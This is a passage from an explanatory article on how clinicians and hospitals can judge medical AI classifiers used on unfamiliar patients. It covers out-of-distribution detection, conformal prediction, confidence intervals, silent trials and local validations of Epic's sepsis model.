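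| Robustness | a model of how often findings and diagnoses occur together | how wrong the model could be before its label changed | a robustness score beside the label |
| Abstention | a score from another method and a cutoff | whether the score passes the cutoff | no label, and a request to decide without one |
| Conformal prediction | further patients with known diagnoses | which labels to keep | one label, several or none |

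### Limits on age and other inputs

An input limit is a rule such as "give no result for patients aged 18 or over". The program reads the age from the patient's record or from the information stored with the image, and blocks the result if the age is out of range. This would stop the pneumonia classifier from labelling the adult patient, as long as the recorded age is correct.

Choosing the limit involves a trade-off. Laborie and colleagues reported that most of the mistakes an X-ray program for adults made in children were in those aged two or younger. A minimum age of three would have prevented those mistakes, but it would also have withheld every correct result for that age group.

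Checking each input separately can miss odd combinations. Suppose the children in a training set are up to 15 years old and weigh between 3 and 80 kilograms. A two-year-old whose recorded weight is 70 kilograms passes both checks but resembles nobody in the data. Developers also have to think of each limit in advance, and an age limit does not detect a new scanner or a rare disease.

### Why a classifier's own confidence is a poor warning

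A classifier's own score doesn't measure how similar a patient is to the training data, although warning the physician whenever the score is close to 50% can identify borderline patients of a familiar kind. A classifier with two categories must divide 100% between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", even for an image unlike any in its training data, such as a photograph of a dog.

The score can even become more extreme as patients become less like those in the training data, as the dengue model's did when it extended its age slope to a 60-year-old. Many neural networks are piecewise linear and similarly extend straight lines far from the training data.

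*Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* describes an infant with a large amount of fluid around the heart. The heart's outline on the X-ray was markedly enlarged and round, but the model missed the condition. The article presents this as a case where "model confidence exceeds competence".

Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, tested how well a network's low confidence warns that a scan is unfamiliar. They trained a network to distinguish two grades of brain tumour on adults' MRI scans, then gave it unfamiliar scans, including distorted images, children's scans and scans of other organs. The AUC, which measures how well the warning ranks unfamiliar scans above familiar ones, was 0.47, no better than chance. It was 0.86 in an easier test, in which the network had learned to recognize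 organs on small CT images.

*CURE-OOD* (2026) reports similar failures for models that predict patients' survival from scans. Four existing methods for detecting scans made with different machine settings had average AUCs between 0.41 and 0.49. The same changes in settings generally made the survival predictions less accurate, so warnings would have been useful.

### Measuring distance from the training data

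A distance method compares the new patient directly with the training patients. For images, most of these methods compare features (the numbers a network computes internally) instead of pixels.

1. The developers run the training images through the network and record the features of each.
2. They summarize where these features lie, for example by fitting a probability distribution to them.
3. The software computes the features of a new image and gives it a warning score, which is high if the features are far from the others or improbable.
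4. If the score passes a cutoff, the software warns the physician.

For the second step, Lotfi and colleagues used a normalizing flow, a model that estimates how probable a set of features is. The flow doesn't alter the classifier, so a hospital could in principle add it to a product that a regulator has already authorized.

The table shows how many familiar scans the software would flag if the cutoff were low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

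| Scans given to the adult brain-tumour network | AUC | Familiar scans wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abdomen or lower spine | 1.00 | 0% |
| Brain tumours, scanned with a contrast agent | 0.96 | 15% |
| Brain tumours in children | 0.81 | 72% |
| Stroke | 0.59 | 83% |
| Healthy adults | 0.63 | 84% |
| Brain tumours in patients from sub-Saharan Africa | 0.60 | 85% |

The software perfectly detected scans of the wrong part of the body, which a physician would notice anyway. It was much worse at detecting children. In a clinic where 50 of 1,000 patients are children, it would flag about 48 of the children but also about 680 adults, so only one warning in 15 would concern a child. Physicians would probably soon ignore the warnings.

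Even the AUC of 0.81 may overstate how well the software detects age. The 99 children's scans came from a different collection, so the software may have responded partly to differences in equipment or image processing.

*Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that largely avoids this problem, because all the patients came from one intensive-care database. Patients over 70 were the familiar group and the rest were unfamiliar. The researchers removed the age column and tested whether eight detectors, including their own, could separate the groups using the remaining data. The AUCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.51, which is no better than guessing.

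The task was harder than telling children from adults, since a 69-year-old and a 71-year-old may have almost identical test results. The failure also doesn't show a classifier would do badly on the younger patients. But the missing age column would have separated the groups perfectly, so a hospital concerned about age is better off checking the recorded age than expecting a detector to infer it.

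Larger recording errors are also easier for the software to detect. When Canevaro and colleagues multiplied one measurement by 10, as a misplaced decimal point would, the AUCs were between 0.51 and 0.65. When they multiplied it by 1,000, the AUCs were between 0.64 and 0.90. A simple limit on each measurement would catch many such errors.

Detectors do well when the difference is visible throughout the image. Karimi, Farnia and Bae built one to find side views among frontal chest X-rays (*Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, 2025). It was right for 97.5% of the images, and every image it flagged was a side view. Such a detector could be valuable in an automated system that would otherwise send side views to a classifier for frontal ones. The result doesn't show that the detector could recognize an adult.

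### An unusual patient may still get a correct result

Software that detected every unfamiliar patient would still not detect errors perfectly. *PLUTO* describes a program trained on children's X-rays to locate the lungs in side views. On a scale from 0 to 1, its best version scored 0.88 to 0.89 on children and 0.79 to 0.81 on adults, so a warning for every adult would often have been unnecessary. However, each of the two adult test sets had only 100 images, and finding the lungs is easier than diagnosing lung disease.

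*Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* found that a commercial program for adults performed acceptably on children overall, and significantly better at ages 7 to 14 than at ages 2 to 6.

A classifier can also be wrong about patients who resemble its training data. A distance method might not flag the untreated pneumothoraces that the chest X-ray model often missed, because the training data included such patients and their images are not necessarily unusual.

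*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) shows that a change can be detectable without being harmful. The researchers used two chest X-ray classifiers that describe each image with 1,024 features and convert these into 18 outputs. Because there are far more features than outputs, the features can change without affecting any output. The researchers made six such changes. A monitor that tracked the features raised an alarm every time, although no patient's result had changed, while one that tracked five of the outputs raised none.

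They also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, including blurring and rotation. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the output monitor in 52%. These rates do not apply to individual patients, because the monitors compared batches of 200 images. Both classifiers had also fallen short of the minimum AUC that the researchers had set in advance.

The method that best detects unfamiliar images may be poor at identifying which results to withhold. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) studied a classifier that identifies which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. They trained other networks on the same images for different tasks, such as recognizing which scanner made the image, and combined each network with eight measures of uncertainty.

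The scanner networks were best at spotting images from other hospitals. But the anatomy classifier was generally more accurate on the remaining images when the researchers used its own warnings, rather than the scanner networks', to decide which images it should skip. A hospital that wants to detect equipment changes may therefore need different software from one that wants to catch errors about individual patients.

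### Disagreement among several models

Disagreement between models can show that a prediction depends heavily on which patients happened to be in the training data. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, illustrate this with a public dataset on heart disease. They drew 1,000 random resamples of the data and trained a model on each. One patient's predicted risk was 55%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points across the models, and another's was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. A physician who saw these figures might order more tests for the second patient.

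Training many neural networks takes a lot of computation. Monte Carlo dropout takes less because it uses only one network. It repeats the prediction, randomly switching off some parts of the network each time, and measures how much the results vary.

As noted earlier, models trained on resampled data from children can agree about an adult and all be wrong. More data on children can even make the problem worse. The standard 95% prediction interval for a straight-line model shows why. Its margin on either side of the prediction is:

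margin = t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / ((n − 1) × sₓ²))

Here n is the number of training patients, x is the new patient's age, and x̄ and sₓ are the average and standard deviation of the training patients' ages. The values t and s set the overall scale. The term (x − x̄)² widens the interval for patients far from the average age.

Suppose a model predicts a blood measurement from age, and the training patients are children with an average age of 8 and a standard deviation of 4 years. With 100 children, the prediction interval is about 64% wider for a 60-year-old than for an 8-year-old. With 5,000 children, it is less than 2% wider, although the data contain no adults. The formula for the interval assumes that the straight line fitted to the children continues to age 60. Data from more children make the estimate of the line more precise but provide no evidence for that assumption.

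### Robustness to errors in the model

*Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) proposes measuring how wrong a model could be before its label for a patient would change. This avoids estimating how wrong the model actually is, which is difficult when the patient comes from a new population.

Their method applies to classifiers that estimate p(c, f), the probability that diagnosis c and findings f occur together. Such a classifier chooses the diagnosis with the highest p(c, f). To represent possible errors, the method replaces a share ε of the estimated distribution p with any other distribution p*:

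(1 − ε) × p + ε × p*

The robustness score is the smallest ε that could change the label. In the worst case, p* gives all its probability to the second most likely diagnosis with the same findings. If d is the difference in p(c, f) between the top two diagnoses, the label can change once ε / (1 − ε) reaches d, so:

ε = d / (1 + d)

This score accounts for how common the findings are. Suppose a set of findings occurs in 10% of patients and the model gives those patients an 80% chance of pneumonia. Then d = 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.06, and ε is about 5.7%. Another set occurs in 0.1% of patients, and the model gives them a 99% chance. Then d = 0.001 × (0.99 − 0.01) = 0.00098, and ε is about 0.1%. The second group has a higher predicted probability, but a much smaller error could change its label.

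Detavernier and De Bock conclude from experiments that robustness scores kept working well with small training sets and under distribution shift, while ordinary uncertainty measures got worse. They used simulated data with four features and a simple type of classifier, so the result may not carry over to X-rays. A physician could use the score to see which of a classifier's results are more fragile than others, but it is not a probability of being right, so a score of 5.7% should not be read as a success rate.

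### Declining to answer

Software can use any of these scores for the selective prediction described earlier, by abstaining when the score passes a cutoff.

One way to choose the cutoff is to assign a penalty to each outcome. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct answer and 0.2 for abstaining. If the software has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so it should answer only when p is at least 80%. This works only if p is correct for the patient at hand. A dengue model that gives a 60-year-old a 98% risk would easily pass the cutoff, even if that figure were wrong.

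*When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* (Sikar, Garcez and colleagues, 2024) describes a method with a similar weakness. For each label, the method averages the outputs of correct predictions and accepts a new prediction only if its output is close enough to that average. The researchers tested it on handwritten digits and everyday photographs. Because the method compares outputs, not images, an extreme score for an adult could look like a typical correct answer about a child.

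Developers can also train a second model to predict when the first will be right. Valente, Paredes and Henriques (2021), in *Personalized and Reliable Decision Sets*, did this for sets of simple medical rules, giving each rule more weight when it was likely to be correct for the patient. On a heart disease dataset, this gave an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.84 when each rule was weighted by its overall accuracy. But the second model is trained on the same patients as the rules, and if those patients are all children, the data don't show when the rules fail in adults.

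*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies a form of abstention that can guarantee individual answers. The software answers only when every permitted rule that fits the training data gives the same answer. Suppose the permitted rules flag children whose blood marker is above some cutoff. In the training data, every healthy child has a value of 10 or less and every sick child has 14 or more, so any cutoff between 10 and 14 fits. The software will flag a child with a value of 16 but abstain at 12, because only some of those cutoffs would flag that child.

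If one of the permitted rules is the true one, every answer is correct, even for a patient from a different population. The adult patient shows how much depends on that condition. If the developers assume a single cutoff for all ages, the software will also flag an adult with a value of 16. If they allow adults to have a different cutoff, the children's data place no limits on it, and the software will abstain for every adult. Data from children cannot show which assumption is right. (Balcan and colleagues also extend the theory to cases where no rule fits perfectly, as is usual in medicine.)

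Abstaining can also harm patients. In the experiment described earlier, clinicians missed more treatments when the software abstained than when they worked without AI.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels that contains the true diagnosis at a chosen rate (the coverage), such as 90%. The method works with almost any classifier, but needs a calibration set of patients with known diagnoses who weren't in the training data. With 99 such patients, the procedure is as follows.

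1. For each patient, compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
2. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cutoff.
3. For a new patient, keep every label whose score would be no higher than the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.7, so the software keeps any label with a probability of at least 30%. If the classifier gives a 95% chance of pneumonia, the physician sees only "pneumonia". If it gives 60%, the physician sees both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". With a cutoff of 0.4, a label would need at least 60%, so a patient with a 55% chance of pneumonia would get an empty set.

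The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. This holds even if the classifier's probabilities are poorly calibrated.

At 90% coverage, a single label on the screen can be less than 90% likely to be right. Suppose 20 of 100 patients get both labels and 80 get one. The 20 double sets always include the correct label, so 90% coverage requires only 70 of the 80 single labels, or 87.5%, to be correct.

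### Coverage for groups and for single patients

The guarantee is also an average over patients, so it can hide a weak group, just as overall accuracy can.

| | Patients | Sets containing the true diagnosis | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 900 | 846 | 94% |
| Older patients | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The software keeps its promise of 90%, but for older patients its sets are right only slightly more than half the time.

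Calculating a separate cutoff for each group from calibration patients in that group fixes this. The argument about ranks then applies within each group, so older patients also get 90% coverage. However, if the classifier is poor at diagnosing older patients, many more of them will get both labels, which tells the physician little.

Each group needs at least nine calibration patients for a 90% guarantee. With fewer, no cutoff is high enough, and the software would have to list every possible label for every patient in the group. Nine are seldom enough in practice, because coverage depends on which patients happen to be in the calibration set. The standard deviation of coverage is about 9 percentage points with 9 patients, 3 with 99 and 1 with 999. Dividing patients by several features at once, such as age, sex and hospital, quickly leaves too few in each group.

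Dividing patients into ever finer groups can't produce a guarantee for each individual. Kompa and colleagues compare a guarantee averaged over patients to the average survival rate for a cancer, and an individual guarantee to a survival rate based on the patient's own features. They explain that an individual guarantee is impossible in general without further assumptions. When patients are described in enough detail, no earlier patient exactly matches the new one, so the data alone cannot rule out either diagnosis. A method that guaranteed 90% coverage for every possible patient would have to include each diagnosis at least 90% of the time, whether or not it was correct.

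Conformal prediction also generally loses its guarantee under distribution shift. Kompa and colleagues cite an extension for covariate shift, which gives more weight to calibration patients who resemble those the software will be used on. A clinic with many teenagers could give more weight to the teenagers in the calibration set. But if the calibration set contains only children, no weighting can make it represent adults. To obtain even the group-wise guarantee for adults, users of the pneumonia classifier would first have to collect X-rays from adults with confirmed diagnoses.

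## Checks a clinician and a hospital can make

Collecting those X-rays could take months. A physician who has to decide today about an adult patient can ask five questions to determine how much weight to give the label.

1. Does the patient belong to the population for which the developer or regulator says the classifier may be used? If not, the physician should not use the label. If the documents give no ages, the physician needs a good answer to the next question.
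2. Has anyone reported results for patients like this one, on how many cases and with what margin of error? Good results from several hundred patients justify use. Results from a few dozen justify use only with a confirmatory test.
3. Does the disease look different in this group, or is it much more or less common than in the test set? If it looks different, the physician should confirm the result. If only its prevalence differs, the physician can recalculate the predictive values and then decide.
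4. Did staff obtain the input in the same way as in the test? If the patient was in a different position or the machine differs in a way that matters, the physician should repeat the examination or not use the label.
5. Does the label conflict with independent findings, such as temperature, oxygen level or blood tests? If so, the physician needs a further test before acting on it.

Before seeing the label, the physician can answer the first four questions and should form an opinion about the patient, so that answering the fifth means comparing two separate judgements.

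### An older patient and a pediatric classifier

Suppose the classifier from Guangzhou flags two patients, a 72-year-old and a four-year-old.

| Question | 72-year-old | Four-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| In the stated population? | no, children only | yes |
| Results for such patients? | none | 92.8% on 624 images of children |
| Different disease or prevalence? | probably both | pneumonia is probably rarer than in the collection |
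| Same kind of input? | doubtful, X-rayed in bed | yes |
| Conflict with other findings? | no, the patient has a fever and low oxygen | yes, no fever and normal oxygen |
| Decision | no use | use with a confirmatory test |

The first answer alone rules out using the label for the 72-year-old. The fever and low oxygen level are reasons to suspect pneumonia whatever the label is, but their agreement with the flag doesn't show that the classifier works on adults. The label also shouldn't be used when it reports no pneumonia, so a negative result should not delay a scan or treatment that the physician would otherwise have ordered.

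The four-year-old's case passes the first two questions, but the reliability of the result also depends on prevalence. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both about 93%, and one in ten children X-rayed at the clinic has pneumonia. A flag is then right about 60% of the time, and a clearance about 99% of the time. The physician could reasonably accept a clearance if nothing else about the child was worrying, but should confirm a flag, especially in a child with no fever.

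Prevalence is likely to matter for purchased products too. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) note in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, that studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly have a disease prevalence of about 50%. Developers choose this prevalence to keep the studies small, but the resulting predictive values rarely apply to an ordinary clinic.

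A different classifier might be approved for adults of all ages but have no published results for older patients. If the hospital had tested it on 30 patients over 70 and found it correct for 24 of them, the 72-year-old's physician would have a relevant figure. The physician would then have to decide how far to trust a figure from 30 patients.

### What 24 correct out of 30 shows

The classifier was right for 80% of the 30 patients, but another 30 would probably give a different percentage. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples:

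(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of patients and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.80 and n = 30, the middle of the interval is 0.766 and the margin on either side is 0.139, so it runs from about 63% to 90%.

| Correct results | Observed accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 63% to 90% |
| 64 of 80 | 80% | 70% to 87% |
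| 240 of 300 | 80% | 75% to 84% |

If the classifier were right for 92% of older patients, it would have only about a 3% chance of getting 24 or fewer of the 30 right. The hospital therefore has reasonable evidence that the classifier does worse on older patients than its 92% average, but can't tell whether it is right for two-thirds of them or nearly nine-tenths. For the 72-year-old, this justifies using the label only with a confirmatory test.

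Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it is calculated only from patients who have the disease. If ten of the 30 patients had pneumonia and the classifier found eight, the interval for sensitivity runs from 49% to 94%. Estimating a sensitivity of around 80% to within ten points takes about 60 patients with pneumonia. If one in ten of the older patients it X-rays has pneumonia, the hospital needs results from about 600 older patients. A hospital that X-rays 20 such patients a day could collect those results in a month.

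Published figures often lack a confidence interval. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, criticize medical researchers for reporting performance to two or three decimal places without a measure of uncertainty, often from test sets too small to support such precision. A physician who knows the number of patients and the number of correct results can calculate the interval with an online tool.

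### A silent trial

A hospital can test a classifier on its own patients before any physician relies on it. In a silent trial, the classifier runs on current patients in the setting where the hospital plans to use it, but the staff treating them don't see its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* describes this stage as receiving less attention than development or formal clinical evaluation.

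A local audit based on a silent trial could work as follows.

1. The hospital chooses the patient groups and the minimum acceptable performance in writing, before seeing any results. For a chest X-ray classifier, the groups might include patients over 70, patients X-rayed in bed and patients with a chest drain. Software that searches for weak groups can suggest others.
2. The hospital runs the classifier on every eligible patient for a fixed period, using the version and threshold it intends to use in practice.
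3. Specialists who haven't seen the classifier's output establish a reference diagnosis, for cleared patients as well as flagged ones.
4. The hospital compares sensitivity, specificity and predictive values between the groups, giving the number of patients and an interval for each.
5. For each group, the hospital decides whether to use the classifier, change the threshold, require a confirmatory test or block the output.

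Hiding an untested classifier's output from physicians protects patients from its errors and keeps the output from biasing the results. If physicians can see a flag, they may order more tests for that patient and find disease they would otherwise have missed. The classifier will then appear more accurate than it is.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals deploy AI, cites a finding that no formal guidance exists for silent trials and that researchers use different terms and report different things. Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration, is working on guidance. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become a mandatory step in adopting medical AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

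### Checking the patients the classifier cleared

The third step is the most expensive, so hospitals may check only the flagged patients, who often need further tests anyway. This causes an error called verification bias. Suppose 100 of 1,000 adults have pneumonia, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Hospital checks everyone | Hospital checks flagged patients only | Hospital checks all flagged patients and a random tenth of the cleared |
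|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, flagged | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Pneumonia, cleared | 40 | 0 found | 4 found |
| No pneumonia, flagged | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| No pneumonia, cleared | 810 | 0 found | 81 found |
| Apparent sensitivity | 60% | 100% | 94% |
| Apparent specificity | 90% | 0% | 47% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If the hospital checks only flagged patients, it will never find the cases the classifier missed, so the classifier will appear to detect every case of pneumonia. The positive predictive value will still be correct, because it is calculated only from flagged patients.

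Checking a random tenth of the cleared patients makes it possible to correct the bias. Each checked patient represents ten cleared patients, so the four missed cases represent 40, and the estimated sensitivity is 60 / (60 + 40), or 60%. This estimate is imprecise because the Wilson interval for four cases among 85 patients runs from about 2% to 11%. The classifier may have missed between 16 and 98 cases among the 850 patients it cleared, so its true sensitivity could be between 38% and 79%.

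The correction works only if the hospital randomly chooses which cleared patients to check. Patients who come back because they feel worse are more likely to have pneumonia than other cleared patients, so multiplying their cases by ten would greatly exaggerate the number missed.

A model's sensitivity can also look better than it is when the reference diagnosis depends on what physicians chose to do. Studies of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, often identify cases from hospital records. A common rule counts a patient as having had an infection only if physicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If both the physicians and the model miss a case, it is left out of the count and doesn't lower the model's measured sensitivity.

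### Local tests of the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US company that supplies health-record software, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an AUC of only 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* by Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), the model found 33% of sepsis cases at the alert threshold used in the Michigan study, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

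Part of the gap came from the reference diagnosis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that the company had identified sepsis from billing codes, which are an imprecise record of whether and when a patient developed it.

The Epic sepsis model's AUC also varied between hospitals, from 0.54 to 0.72 in a later study of nine hospitals that Patel and colleagues include in their review. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Pooling all the tests of the first version gave an AUC of 0.65.

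In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 adult hospital visits at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. To compare the health systems, the researchers chose a threshold for each that would find 60% of its sepsis cases.

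| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version was better than the first at every site. When Wong and colleagues ran the first version in the background on the same patients, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. But even with the second version, about three to seven patients without sepsis received an alert for every one with sepsis.

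One hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to find 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would have found fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of evaluation and before a blood count was available. Wong and colleagues left them out on Epic's advice, because the model's early scores are unreliable without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model found about 42% of all cases there (0.60 × 0.70).

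The four health systems were already using the new version to alert staff, so its alerts may have led physicians to order more cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. They consider a large effect less likely because the older version had also sent alerts and the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch to the new one.

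### Errors by age in a silent run

Three hospitals in the Boston area avoided that problem by running the second version silently for 11 weeks in 2024. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), reports the results for 31,951 hospital visits at the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. The hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients. The last column is calculated from the others.

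| Age | Sepsis cases | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 0.87 | 35% | 99% | 23% | 99% |
| 34–69 | 445 | 0.86 | 59% | 91% | 16% | 90% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 0.75 | 67% | 68% | 14% | 68% |
| All | 1,049 | 0.86 | 62% | 88% | 15% | 87% |

Overall accuracy was highest in the youngest group, where sepsis was rare and the model missed 35 of the 54 cases. The group is small, but the Wilson interval for its sensitivity is 24% to 49%, well below the 62% for all patients.

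The AUC would not have revealed this weakness either, because it was slightly higher for younger patients than for all patients. Wong and colleagues compared AUCs by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those associated with the rate of sepsis, but that comparison could have missed a similar weakness.

A physician treating a 72-year-old can see from this table that about one in three patients over 69 without sepsis triggers an alert at some point. A higher threshold for older patients would reduce these false alarms but miss more cases. It could not raise the AUC of 0.75, so the model would still be worse at separating patients with sepsis from those without it in the older group than in the younger one. A lower threshold for younger patients could find many of the missed cases but would cause more false alarms.

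Even these figures overstate how reliable a single alert is. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but for the table Tuttle and colleagues counted each hospital visit once, using its highest relevant score. When they examined the scores hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and only about 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for every true one. This analysis is strict, since it counts an alert more than eight hours before sepsis as false, but a physician receives alerts one at a time and needs to know what to do about the patient now.

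In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested another locally trained model on 198,494 patient visits and found that its performance varied substantially among three common definitions of sepsis. A hospital should therefore choose its definition before the trial, or it may be tempted to pick the one that makes the model look best.

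Local tests sometimes confirm that a model performs well. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a different sepsis model, at four community hospital sites and found AUCs from 0.906 to 0.960. Epic's model for predicting patient deterioration had a pooled AUC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 Epic had reported, although its AUC was only 0.63 in one small group of Covid patients.

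### Can busy clinicians do this?

Physicians don't have time for most of the work of checking a classifier, but most of that work doesn't have to be done by a physician or repeated for each patient. A physician who sees a patient every 15 minutes can't run a silent trial and will rarely have time to search for a validation paper. Klontzas and colleagues criticize the current "buyer beware" approach, which leaves users to judge a product's value with little guidance.

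| Check | Who is best placed to do it |
|---|---|
| State the patients' ages and other limits, with results and case numbers for each group | vendor |
| Report changes in performance after an update | vendor |
| Block or mark results for patients outside the stated population | vendor and hospital |
| Run a silent trial, set the threshold and measure errors by group | hospital |
| Repeat the checks after a change in equipment, patients or software | hospital |
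| Notice an unusual patient or a poor image | physician or technician |
| Compare the label with independent findings | physician |

Vendors can't do all the checks, because they don't know each hospital's patients, equipment and routines. The first Epic sepsis model shows the risk of relying only on a vendor's average performance. But hospitals shouldn't have to run tests to find out a product's age range when the vendor already knows whose data it used.

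Professional guidance increasingly recommends that hospitals test AI products themselves. Klontzas and colleagues advise hospitals to do this on their own data, even after a product has received the CE mark that medical devices need for sale in the European Union. The test data should reflect the hospital's patients and imaging methods, and the results should cover clinically important groups. The American College of Radiology's first practice parameter (a type of professional guideline) for AI in imaging advises radiology practices to set up an oversight group, keep a list of their AI tools with versions and intended uses, test each tool locally before deployment and monitor it afterwards.

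Some hospitals already have such a group. *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* describes the board at a large UK teaching hospital, which meets monthly and includes radiologists, radiographers, emergency physicians, computer specialists and managers. According to *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, hospitals can take this approach without building their own models, by buying a widely trained one, testing it locally and adjusting the threshold where necessary.

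A small hospital may have neither the staff nor enough patients for this check. Even the three Boston-area hospitals recorded only 54 sepsis cases in patients under 34 during the 11 weeks studied. Hospitals can share the work by agreeing on groups, a threshold and a reference diagnosis, then combining their counts. The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues analyzed their data separately and pooled the results without exchanging patient data.

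If the vendor and hospital do their part, the physician's check can be brief. Beside the label, the screen could show how many patients in the same age group the hospital has tested and how often a flag was correct. The physician would still have to consider whether this patient or image is unusual and whether other findings point to a different diagnosis, as a careful physician does with any test result. If nobody has collected the figures, the screen should show that, so the physician knows to confirm the result before acting on it.
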